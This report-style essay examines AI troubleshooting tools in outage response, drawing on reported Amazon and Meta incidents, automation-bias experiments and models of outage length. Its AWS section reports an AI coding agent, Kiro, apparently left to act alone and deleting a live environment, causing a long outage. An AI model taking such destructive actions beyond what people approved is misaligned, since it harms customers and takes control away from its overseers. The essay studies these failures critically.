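Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but didn't give a duration; the reported duration was 13 hours. Amazon also said the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said the engineer had "broader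 permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was another such event. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two outages, both small and "entirely foreseeable", in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Yet according to The Decoder, the company also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Its statement in Sherwood News' *Amazon’s AI bots have been behind multiple AWS outages* also refers to "these brief events" in the plural. Most likely, something did happen but customers didn't notice it.

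Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The statement to Sherwood News also lists measures to protect resources and better training on "AI-assisted troubleshooting". The training seems somewhat inconsistent with the claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence, though a company might reasonably train its staff whatever the cause.

This case differs from the other two because the engineers reportedly let Kiro act on its own, rather than reading its suggestion and carrying it out themselves. If Kiro had asked permission to delete the environment and an engineer had clicked "yes", the case would belong with the others, as a wrong suggestion that a person approved. The accounts don't say whether Kiro asked, but the senior employee's description suggests that it didn't.

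### Why "user error" and "AI error" can both be true

Each of the three events needed several things to go wrong together.

| Case | What the tool got wrong | What a person did | What let the error do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon retail | Gave inaccurate advice based on an old wiki | Followed the advice | Systems that gave one error a wider effect than they should have |
| Meta | Posted inaccurate technical advice | Acted on it without enough checking | "Unspecified additional issues", according to Engadget's summary of Meta's internal report |
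| Cost Explorer (as reported) | Chose to delete a live environment | Let the tool make changes | Permissions that were too broad and no second approval |

If any one item in a row had been different, the incident would probably have been smaller or would not have happened. A commission error requires both a mistake by the tool and a person who acts on it, so calling the event a "user error" or an "AI error" describes only part of it.

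In its statement on the retail incident, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, but that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because the company's own systems had let a user error spread. Those two claims are compatible only if "the cause" means what Amazon thinks most needs fixing. That is a sensible way to decide on repairs, since limiting how far any mistake can spread also protects against bad advice from colleagues and old manuals. But the AI tool may still have contributed to the incident.

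Amazon and journalists also have opposite incentives when choosing a label. Amazon sells access to Kiro, as Engadget notes, so it has a reason to prefer "user error". Employees told the Financial Times that the company also tracks a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which makes it hard to treat an engineer's reliance on the tool as a private choice. Journalists have a reason to blame the AI, because that makes a better headline than a misconfigured permission.

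Both companies argue that a person or an ordinary tool could have made the same mistake. That is true, but the risk depends on how often such mistakes happen, and on how often people check advice from a tool compared with advice from a colleague. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may be right, but the statements include no figures. Testing the claim would require counting comparable changes made with and without the tools, and how many in each group went wrong.

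A wrong answer from an AI tool can also reach more people than one an engineer gives from memory. A tool that draws on an outdated page can give the same wrong answer to everyone in the company who asks, until somebody corrects the page.

### What is known about the people involved

None of the accounts gives the seniority or experience of the person who followed the advice. Amazon refers in the same statement to "an engineer" and to an "engineering team user error". In the reports on Meta, the person is "an employee" or "an engineer". In the Cost Explorer case, the only person with a stated rank is the senior employee who spoke to the newspaper.

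Of the evidence here, the reported sign-off rule comes closest to showing a link with inexperience. If the email was genuine, an Amazon executive thought less senior staff needed closer supervision when they used AI. That doesn't show that a junior engineer caused the incident, or that junior engineers cause more incidents, because companies commonly have senior staff approve changes regardless of who made the last mistake.

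Clayton's remark that the Meta engineer could have "known better" is weak evidence of inexperience, because it is easy to blame a person's knowledge once everyone knows the advice was wrong. The engineer had asked a question, but experienced engineers do that too. The engineer may still have been new to that particular system.

Neither person is known to have been responding to an incident. The Meta employee had a "technical question", which could have come up during routine work, and Amazon doesn't say what its engineer was trying to do. An on-call operator in the middle of an outage has less time to check an answer, but may also have live readings that contradict it.

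### How far the public record goes

The amount of coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The many articles about Meta rely on the same internal documents and few company statements, and details changed as outlets repeated the story. Knowles, for instance, describes an engineer who asked the agent for help directly, and mentions no forum or second employee.

Incident databases have the same weakness because they are built on press reports. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists only one article about the Meta case and dates the incident to 18 March, although that article places the exposure in the previous week. The OECD's monitor publishes AI-generated summaries. Its *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* leaves out the employee who acted on the advice, which makes it look as if the agent exposed the data by itself. Its *Amazon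 AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) refers to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, whereas the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed the changes and Amazon said that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such summaries will misjudge which actions people took and which the AI took.

The cases also cannot be used to calculate a wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong suggestions that operators carry out. That would require knowing how many wrong suggestions operators rejected, and a rejected suggestion causes no outage for newspapers to report. The two known acceptances could come from a handful of wrong suggestions or from many thousands.

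None of the three cases comes from the control room of a power, water, telephone or transport operator, or from the team that keeps a data centre's cooling and power running. The closest involves Cost Explorer, a cloud provider's tool that only displays spending. This does not show that such operators have had no cases. Amazon publicly described the wiki incident only after a newspaper reported on its internal meeting, and few water utilities have reporters covering their internal meetings.

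## Whether inexperienced staff follow wrong suggestions more often

Inexperienced staff probably follow wrong suggestions more often than experienced staff. The clearest evidence comes from radiology, where researchers gave beginners and specialists the same images and the same wrong advice. But wrong advice misled many specialists too, and beginners seem to gain the most when the advice is right.

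The press cases can't settle whether inexperienced staff follow wrong suggestions more often. In an experiment, the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong and can count how many participants follow them.

In this research, "experience" can mean years in the job, familiarity with the system that has failed, or having seen the tool make a mistake. A technician with twenty years in the job may never have worked on the failed system or seen the tool make a mistake.

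### Beginners in a simulated control room

Some of the experiments closest to infrastructure use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation in which one person supervises a space capsule's life-support system. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used it to test 56 engineering students who had never done the task before.

The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. The student then has to identify the fault and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student controls the affected system by hand. If the student orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red.

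Some students worked without help, and the others had one of three versions of an automated aid. The simplest version named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed. Students could usually check a diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

The aid improved the students' performance and reduced their workload. It also produced automation bias in all three versions, including the one that only named the fault.

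Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that used much the same task. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did, so neither figure is a typical rate. Most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not fully checked it. Only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings followed it. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less.

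In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. They also concluded that people make commission errors in three ways. In the invented pumping-station case, the technician might never open the gateway's connection log, might read "certificate has expired" there but decide that the tool must be right, or might look at the line without taking it in. Requiring operators to open the log would prevent only the first of these errors.

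The students in the first experiment were all beginners, so the results can't show whether experienced operators would have done better. Checking a diagnosis was also easier than in a real outage because each fault had its own recognisable symptoms. A beginner in a real control room may not know which reading would expose a wrong diagnosis.

Professionals make the same kind of error in simulations. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or the tail. The pilots made more right decisions with correct advice than without an aid, but fewer with wrong advice, which they often followed even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing. This conflicts with the AutoCAMS result, where the version of the aid made no difference,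 so it remains unclear whether a tool that only diagnoses is safer than one that also proposes a fix.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports that participants looking for aircraft on conflicting paths were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

Inexperience alone doesn't determine who follows bad advice, because equally inexperienced people can differ a great deal. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults a simulated military task with ten seconds for each decision. An automated aid made recommendations that were right 80% of the time, and participants could click a button to check them. The researchers had chosen two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Both groups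 had equal training, but one checked more often and made fewer errors when the advice was wrong. The genetic explanation would need replication.

In the same experiment, average accuracy rose from about 83% without an aid to about 89% with one that was wrong one time in five. This shows why organisations want such tools despite the risk, though part of the gain may come from practice, since participants always did the unaided trials first.

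### Beginners and specialists in radiology

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared mammogram readers by experience. The 27 readers rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with help from a simulated AI that gave a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, reports that readers were right roughly 80% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

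The drop in beginners' accuracy from 80% with correct advice to 19.8% with wrong advice reflects both the loss of useful help and the harm from a misleading suggestion. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would isolate the harm. Beginners may have accepted fewer than 80.2% of the wrong suggestions, because a reader can reject a suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. Specialists would probably have been right more often without any AI, so the gap between 19.8% and 45.5% partly reflects their greater skill.

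A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), does include readings without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

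| Readers | Right despite a wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | Called the harmless spot "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI (Kim and colleagues) | Same spots, marked by the AI (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the beginners dismissed the harmless spots exactly as often as the specialists did. They became less confident in dismissing them only when the AI had marked the spots. The beginners also recommended 21 follow-up scans for these spots with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The specialists recommended 6 with the AI and 8 without it.

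This is the strongest evidence here that beginners are more suggestible and don't merely know less. But the study was small, with three readers and 30 ratings in each group. Lowering a certainty rating is also a milder error than carrying out a wrong fix, and some of the beginners only moved from "certainly not" to "likely not". The procedure may also have encouraged reliance on the AI, because Kim and colleagues showed the readers five correct examples to build their trust, then told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

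Very experienced readers in the mammography experiment were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, but the false marks in the aneurysm experiment had no measurable effect on specialists. The difference may be due to chance, since the aneurysm experiment included only three specialists, or dismissing a harmless spot may be easier than choosing the right category on a scale.

A third study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images and in some roles also interpret them. Each participant judged three examinations of arms or hands, drawn from a set of 21. They gave their own answer first, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on, and later its diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The AI diagnosed only 12 of the 21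 examinations correctly.

The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong. Among students, it also failed to improve accuracy on images that showed an injury or disease. That result concerns a type of image, so it doesn't show that students followed wrong advice more often. The study therefore supports the view that AI helps students less reliably, but it is weaker evidence on commission errors than the two experiments above. Trust in the AI fell in both groups during the study, which was appropriate because the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 cases.

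### A larger test with nursing students

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. Each participant viewed the vital signs, laboratory results and personal details of ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each patient would soon need emergency care. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for the patients who went on to need it and low concern for the rest.

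According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants saw some cases without AI and others with an AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, its annotations pointing out relevant data, or both.

More accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. A drop of more than 100% is possible if the score measures how well people separate emergencies from stable patients. The score would then fall below zero when a misleading prediction makes someone worry more about the stable patient than the one in danger.

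The annotations had very little influence. Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the annotated data didn't support it. That is a warning for anyone who hopes that an explanation next to a suggestion will let operators catch the errors. (Later sections cover the design of the display and whether operators should give their own judgement first.)

The study provides much more evidence about people in training than about the effect of experience. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, but Ohio State University gives no separate results for students and nurses, and twelve nurses would be a small group to compare with 450 students. The students also differed in how much clinical training they had.

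### Why a beginner might follow a wrong suggestion

The simplest explanation is that beginners can think of fewer possible causes for a fault. When six pumping stations lose contact, an experienced technician might consider the mobile network, an expired certificate and a frozen gateway. A technician in their third week may have only the tool's suggestion. This probably matters in outages, but none of these experiments isolates it, and the aneurysm study shows that it can't be the only reason. In that study, beginners rated harmless spots as more suspicious when the AI had marked them, even though they dismissed many of the same spots without the AI in an earlier or later session.

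Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge and cognitive biases contribute about equally to errors in medical diagnosis, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. If the same is true of operators, beginners will need to learn what else could cause a fault, in addition to any training on biases.

Beginners also have no memory of exceptions, which may be failures of the tool or quirks of the system. In experiments, people who had seen the AutoCAMS aid fail checked it more, and a later section explains how some training uses deliberate errors for this purpose. An experienced operator who starts using a new tool has not seen it fail either. Quirks of the system include the two components in the banking test that always looked slow. None of these experiments tested whether knowing such quirks helps people reject a wrong diagnosis.

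Time pressure could make both problems worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on over-reliance, argues that people may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more time and attention than they have. Beginners need longer to check anything, so the same deadline is harder on them. The ten-second limit in the military simulation applied to every participant, so that experiment can't show how much the limit contributed. Radiologists in the aneurysm study read faster with AI at every level of experience, and beginners' average time fell from 228 to 164 seconds. They may have checked less or searched more efficiently.

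Some beginners defer to the tool even when they have formed their own view. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) explained why they had revised their readings after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between having missed something the AI flagged and trusting the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. These reasons are self-reported, and they don't show whether senior radiologists would defer less.

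Staff who seem to defer to a tool may also be acting out of fear of blame. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An operator might find it easier to defend a failed fix that the tool recommended than one they chose against its advice. That pressure may be stronger for someone on probation, although these studies didn't measure it.

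Fluent wording is the explanation most specific to language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model can state something false in the same confident, well-organised prose as something true, and that readers may mistake good writing for reliability. Beginners have less knowledge to check the model's claims against. However, Sánchez treats the effect of fluent wording on clinicians as untested. The nursing experiment also suggests that over-reliance doesn't require fluent wording, because a red bar with a percentage was enough to cause it.

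### Specialists who follow wrong advice, and beginners who gain

Experienced people can also follow wrong AI suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained to use AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that even the most experienced mammography readers showed automation bias.

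The newer radiology experiments suggest that experience often reduces automation bias but doesn't reliably remove it, and that the size of the reduction depends on the task. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2012, citing earlier research, that expertise does not reduce the bias. The newer results make that claim look too strong.

People can also make too little use of good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 92%, so the physicians with access can't have been following it blindly. An organisation that trains its staff only to distrust the tool could leave them making too little use of its good suggestions.

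Beginners tend to gain the most when the advice is right. In the aneurysm study, the beginners found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the specialists went from 94% to 97%. The beginners also raised more false alarms with AI, although the increase was too small to rule out chance.

Meta makes a similar claim about its own incident response in *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025). DrP is a platform on which engineers write their investigation steps as programs, which run automatically when an alarm goes off. It mostly uses fixed rules and statistics, and the company was still working on adding language models. More than 300 teams at Meta use it. The average time from detection to resolution was 20% shorter for incidents in which engineers used DrP than for other incidents.

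Somani and colleagues write that DrP reduces the load on experts and lets "less experienced and even junior engineers" handle complex investigations. They give no results by experience, so this is the company's impression. Teams also chose whether to adopt the platform, so the 20% may partly reflect differences between the teams. They report that Meta gave up its original aim of complete automation because the programs were hard to keep up to date, the statistical methods produced false results, and some engineers didn't trust the system. DrP now gives recommendations for engineers to validate, but it is unclear how well a junior engineer can validate an investigation that they couldn't have done alone.

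A beginner can follow more wrong advice than a specialist and still benefit more from the tool. Suppose the tool is right in a share *p* of cases. If a person succeeds at rate *R* when the tool is right, *W* when it is wrong and *U* without it, the tool helps that person if:

p × R + (1 − p) × W > U

As a rough illustration, the mammography figures put *R* at 80% for both groups, and *W* at 20% for beginners and 45% for specialists. The values of *U* used here are invented, at 50% for a beginner and 75% for a specialist. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the beginner's success rate rises from 50% to 62%, while the specialist's falls from 75% to about 70%. With these numbers, the tool helps beginners overall even though they follow its errors more often than specialists do.

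The calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is reasonable for a test of image reading but not for a control room. A beginner who has no tool and doesn't know what to do may call for help, which prolongs the outage, but one who follows a wrong suggestion may disconnect the other 34 pumping stations. A tool can therefore raise the success rate and still do more harm than good when some wrong actions are much worse than waiting.

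### How far findings from medicine apply to outages

The percentages from the radiology results are unlikely to apply to outages, but the direction probably does, because it depends little on images. In both settings, a person with limited time and knowledge receives a specific answer from a machine whose advice is usually worth taking.

One reason is how often the advice was wrong. The mammography readers received wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, because the researchers needed enough errors to measure. That rate is plausible for difficult faults, since the agents Clark and colleagues tested misdiagnosed between 27% and 62% of the faults they were given. On routine incidents, a good tool would be right more often, so operators would see fewer wrong suggestions. But they would also have fewer chances to learn that the tool can fail, and the AutoCAMS studies suggest that people with fewer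 such chances check less.

Operators get faster feedback than radiologists. If a restart doesn't help, the alarm usually stays on, whereas a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for months. Fast feedback lets a beginner recover from a wrong suggestion as long as the attempted fix was harmless. It offers little protection when the fix causes damage or eases the symptoms and hides the fault.

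Reading a scan also differs from choosing a fix. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they often still chose the right category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An operator might similarly recognise that a certificate has expired and still restart the gateway because the tool recommends it. Experiments that measure only the diagnosis could therefore underestimate how often people act on wrong advice.

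Open-ended diagnosis may be the closer medical comparison, since operators in an outage rarely have a marked spot to accept or reject. In the GPT-4 trial of this kind of diagnosis, physicians used too little of the model's good advice. The trial used written cases, not live emergencies, so it can't show what physicians would do with a patient deteriorating in front of them.

The largest difference between brain-scan specialists and operators may be in what their experience consists of. The specialists have seen thousands of brains, all with much the same anatomy, while an operator's knowledge is more specific to one network or plant. A rule that restricts the tool for junior grades would therefore not cover a senior engineer who is new to the failed system.

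### What security analysts report

Work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for cyberattacks, resembles incident response in IT. Analysts sort alarms, search past cases and follow written playbooks under time pressure. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 practitioners had used language models before.

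The researchers asked the practitioners to rate five risks, including invented answers and leaks of confidential data. In almost all interviews, the practitioners rated over-reliance highest. They worried most that an analyst would accept a wrong all-clear and let a real attack through.

The participants named lack of expertise as one cause and said that analysts with limited knowledge trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do. This agrees with the radiology results, but it is opinion, not measured behaviour. Only two of the 25 had two years' experience or less, so it mostly reflects how more experienced people see juniors. A few participants admitted that they themselves didn't always verify the output.

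Several other causes they named, including exhaustion, heavy workloads and habit, affect experienced staff just as much. One manager said that people who find the tool works "skip the review, because it's easier", and then keep skipping it. If that is right, a senior analyst who has used a tool successfully for a year might check it less than a nervous newcomer.

One interview participant with more than ten years' experience was in a beginner's position when they had to read the log of an unfamiliar wireless network controller. They said that giving the model the device's documentation along with the log helped a lot. They may well have been right, but they were judging an answer about a device they had never worked with.

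Some of the practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that the models help junior staff most, while others said that only experts can reliably spot the errors. The researchers noted this conflict and propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alarms under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence vary. The same design would suit network technicians or water operators, with simulated faults in place of attacks.

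One security engineer was pleased that juniors could now ask the tool their questions, because this gave seniors more time for important work. Somani and colleagues list the same effect as a benefit of DrP. But when juniors ask a senior colleague, that colleague also has a chance to notice something unusual. At the water utility, someone who remembered last year's gateway replacement might have asked about the certificate before the technician restarted anything.

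## Testing whether the tool shortens or lengthens outages

A suggestion tool shortens outages if its right suggestions save more time than operators spend checking suggestions and recovering from wrong ones. The comparison of success rates for beginners and specialists treated every error as equally bad, whereas a count of minutes can include the time lost to a wrong fix.

### The expected length of an outage

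The expected time to mitigation with the tool, counted from the moment the operator opens the ticket, is:

E = v + p[c·S + (1 − c)·T] + (1 − p)[w·(D + T) + (1 − w)·T]

The values in the table are invented and describe an inexperienced operator.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Time to read and check the suggestion | 2 minutes |
| p | Chance that the suggestion is right | varies |
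| c | Share of right suggestions that the operator accepts | 0.95 |
| w | Share of wrong suggestions that the operator accepts | 0.8 |
| S | Time to mitigation with a right fix | 15 minutes |
| T | Time to mitigation without the tool | 90 minutes |
| D | Delay that a wrong fix adds | 45 minutes |

If the suggestion is right, an operator who accepts it needs S minutes, and one who rejects it needs the usual T. If the suggestion is wrong, an operator who follows it loses D minutes and still has to do the whole diagnosis.

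With p = 0.8, E is 2 + 0.8 × 18.75 + 0.2 × 126, or about 42 minutes, which is less than half the unaided time. With p = 0.3, E is 96 minutes, slightly longer than the unaided time. The two times are equal at p = 0.35. A p of 0.3 is realistic for unfamiliar faults, since the stronger agents in the SREGym test diagnosed and repaired only 15–28% of them.

The same formula can be rearranged to show when the tool helps:

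p × c × (T − S) > v + (1 − p) × w × D

The left side is the time saved by accepting correct suggestions, and the right side is the time lost to checking and wrong fixes. The break-even point is low in this example because the operator is slow without help and a wrong fix adds only 45 minutes.

Now suppose a wrong fix adds 300 minutes, perhaps because it disconnects more pumping stations and someone has to drive to them. At p = 0.8, E rises to 83 minutes and break-even rises to 0.78, so a tool that is right four times out of five barely helps.

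A check before acting can recover much of the loss. If operators must read the gateway's connection log first, v might rise to 5 minutes and w might fall to 0.3, which brings E down from 83 to 56. If the check also made operators reject good suggestions, it would still help until c fell to about 0.5. When a wrong fix adds only 45 minutes, however, the check shortens the average outage by less than two minutes.

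The tool can also lengthen outages for some operators while shortening them for others. An experienced operator might need 40 minutes without the tool and accept 40% of its wrong suggestions. With p = 0.8 and D = 300, the tool would raise that operator's average by 7 minutes, to 47, and lower the beginner's by 7. A trial that pooled equal numbers of both would show no average effect.

The formula also treats the tool's accuracy and the operator's behaviour as unrelated, although people may check a more reliable tool less. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) includes this link in a simulation that calculates the error rate as reliance × (1 − accuracy), with reliance rising slightly as accuracy rises. In the simulation, the tool must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% for novices on complex tasks.

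That 89% threshold is only illustrative, because Tajima took the link between accuracy and reliance from experiments in which online crowdworkers predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and assumed the effects of experience and task complexity. The threshold also differs from the break-even values above because it limits how often people err without accounting for how long each error lasts.

Measuring only how long outages last misses some harms. A fix that ended an outage in ten minutes but injured a line worker would count as a success.

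### How the average can fall while severe outages get longer

Severe outages are often unfamiliar ones, where the tool is less likely to be right and a wrong fix is likely to do more harm. In this invented example, five of every six outages are routine. Any values not shown are the beginner's values used earlier.

| | Routine outages (5 of 6) | Unfamiliar outages (1 of 6) | All outages |
|---|---|---|---|
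| Chance that the suggestion is right | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Delay from a wrong fix | 45 minutes | 300 minutes | – |
| Average length without the tool | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Average length with the tool | 27 minutes | 346 minutes | 80 minutes |

The average outage is 10 minutes shorter, but unfamiliar outages last almost two hours longer. If each outage stops a pumping station whose tank holds five hours' supply, customers still have water after a 240-minute outage but not after a 346-minute one. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the tool had improved the service.

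The average is also unreliable when a few long outages account for most of the lost time, because it then depends heavily on how many of them happened to fall within the period measured. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests a quick test, which is to look back over a year or more of incidents and see whether most of the total impact came from many short ones or a few long ones.

In the beginner's case with p = 0.8 and D = 300, 76 of every 100 outages last 17 minutes, 8 last 92 minutes and 16 last 392 minutes. The average measured over 50 such outages would typically be off by about 19 minutes, more than twice the tool's true benefit of 7 minutes.

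In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering, Davidovič used simulations to examine mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation. He concluded that they are poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends, although companies use them to evaluate product purchases. Large companies have this problem too. A slide deck published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, lists 103, 173 and 609 incidents in 2019 for three companies from the Google research. A water utility would probably need many years to collect that many comparable outages.

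### Two published improvements

The largest published reduction in outage time comes from a Microsoft experiment with a tool called Nissist (An, Yang and colleagues, *Nissist*, 2024). The tool turns runbooks and past incident records into small linked steps, suggests the next step and carries it out where it can. Twenty on-call engineers, both new and experienced, each worked on five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist cut time to mitigation by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones.

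A reduction of 98.93% would turn an hour into 39 seconds. That is believable if the engineers who worked by hand had to find and read long guides while Nissist ran the queries automatically. But the reduction would then reflect automatic execution as well as the quality of the suggestions, so a tool that only gives advice may save much less time.

An and colleagues report only percentages, not times in minutes, and don't break down the results by experience. They limited the experiment to 30 to 60 minutes per engineer, so it can't represent outages that last for hours. Nissist handled 77% of simple and 53% of hard incidents without human help, but the paper doesn't report how often it suggested a wrong step or whether engineers followed one. The paper also doesn't report whether the tool's knowledge base excluded the records of the five test incidents. If those records were included, the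 tool could have looked up the answers.

Speeding up the right fixes also can't make up for wrong ones that cause long delays. In the example where a wrong fix loses 300 minutes, cutting S from 15 minutes to one would lower the beginner's average only from 83 minutes to 72.

An and colleagues also found that, across about 1,000 serious incidents at Microsoft, the average time to mitigation was 60% shorter when a runbook existed. This compares different incidents, and teams tend to write runbooks for faults they have seen before, which would probably be quicker to fix even without one.

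Krafton, a games publisher, has figures from live operation. According to TechTarget, its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its detection time from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to a conference in June.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that outages became shorter but not why. Krafton had spent nine years changing how it handles incidents, including replacing five monitoring tools with one and reorganising how its teams respond. Its engineer Junghun Kim credits this response platform and "not some sort of AI magic". His explanation deserves some weight because he was speaking at a conference held by a company that sells the AI, where he could easily have credited it.

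The recent average may also be based on few incidents. If it covers the 24 incidents in 2026, one additional four-hour outage would raise it from 10.3 minutes to about 19.5.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Operators can easily be asked whether the tool saves them time, but their answers may be unreliable. The best-known evidence for this comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

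Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%.

The trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown it found applies to older tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new participants. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable but believes that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier.

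People's estimates may still be too high. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, but it can't rule out other reasons, such as different kinds of work.

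None of these participants was dealing with an outage. An operator gets clearer feedback than a developer who finishes a piece of code, because the operator can see when service returns. But the operator still has to guess how long the outage would have lasted without the tool, and the developers got that kind of guess wrong.

In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Salter (2026) reports advice from two incident specialists, Beth Adele Long and John Allspaw. Long recommends running a pilot and asking the engineers what they think, since they tend to be blunt. Allspaw cites METR's first trial to warn that people may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Engineers can say whether a tool is annoying, but a pilot also needs to record times and errors.

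### A trial in four stages

An organisation can collect the formula's values in four stages, starting with the stages that carry no risk to the service. Each stage supplies a different subset of the values.

| Stage | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | How often the tool is right (p), by type of fault | What operators do with the suggestions |
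| Silent running | The same on current incidents, and whether the suggestion comes early enough | What operators do with the suggestions |
| Simulated incidents | Checking time (v), acceptance rates (c and w), recovery from wrong fixes (D) | How people behave once the tool is routine |
| Limited live use | Actual outage times with and without the tool | Rare disasters |

In a replay test, the testers run the tool on past incidents and give it only the information that was available when each one began. They have to remove the incident's own resolution, all later tickets and any later changes to runbooks, because otherwise the tool may find the answer there. At the water utility, a ticket written the next morning would say that the certificate had expired, and a tool that found that ticket would get credit for a diagnosis it could not have made that night.

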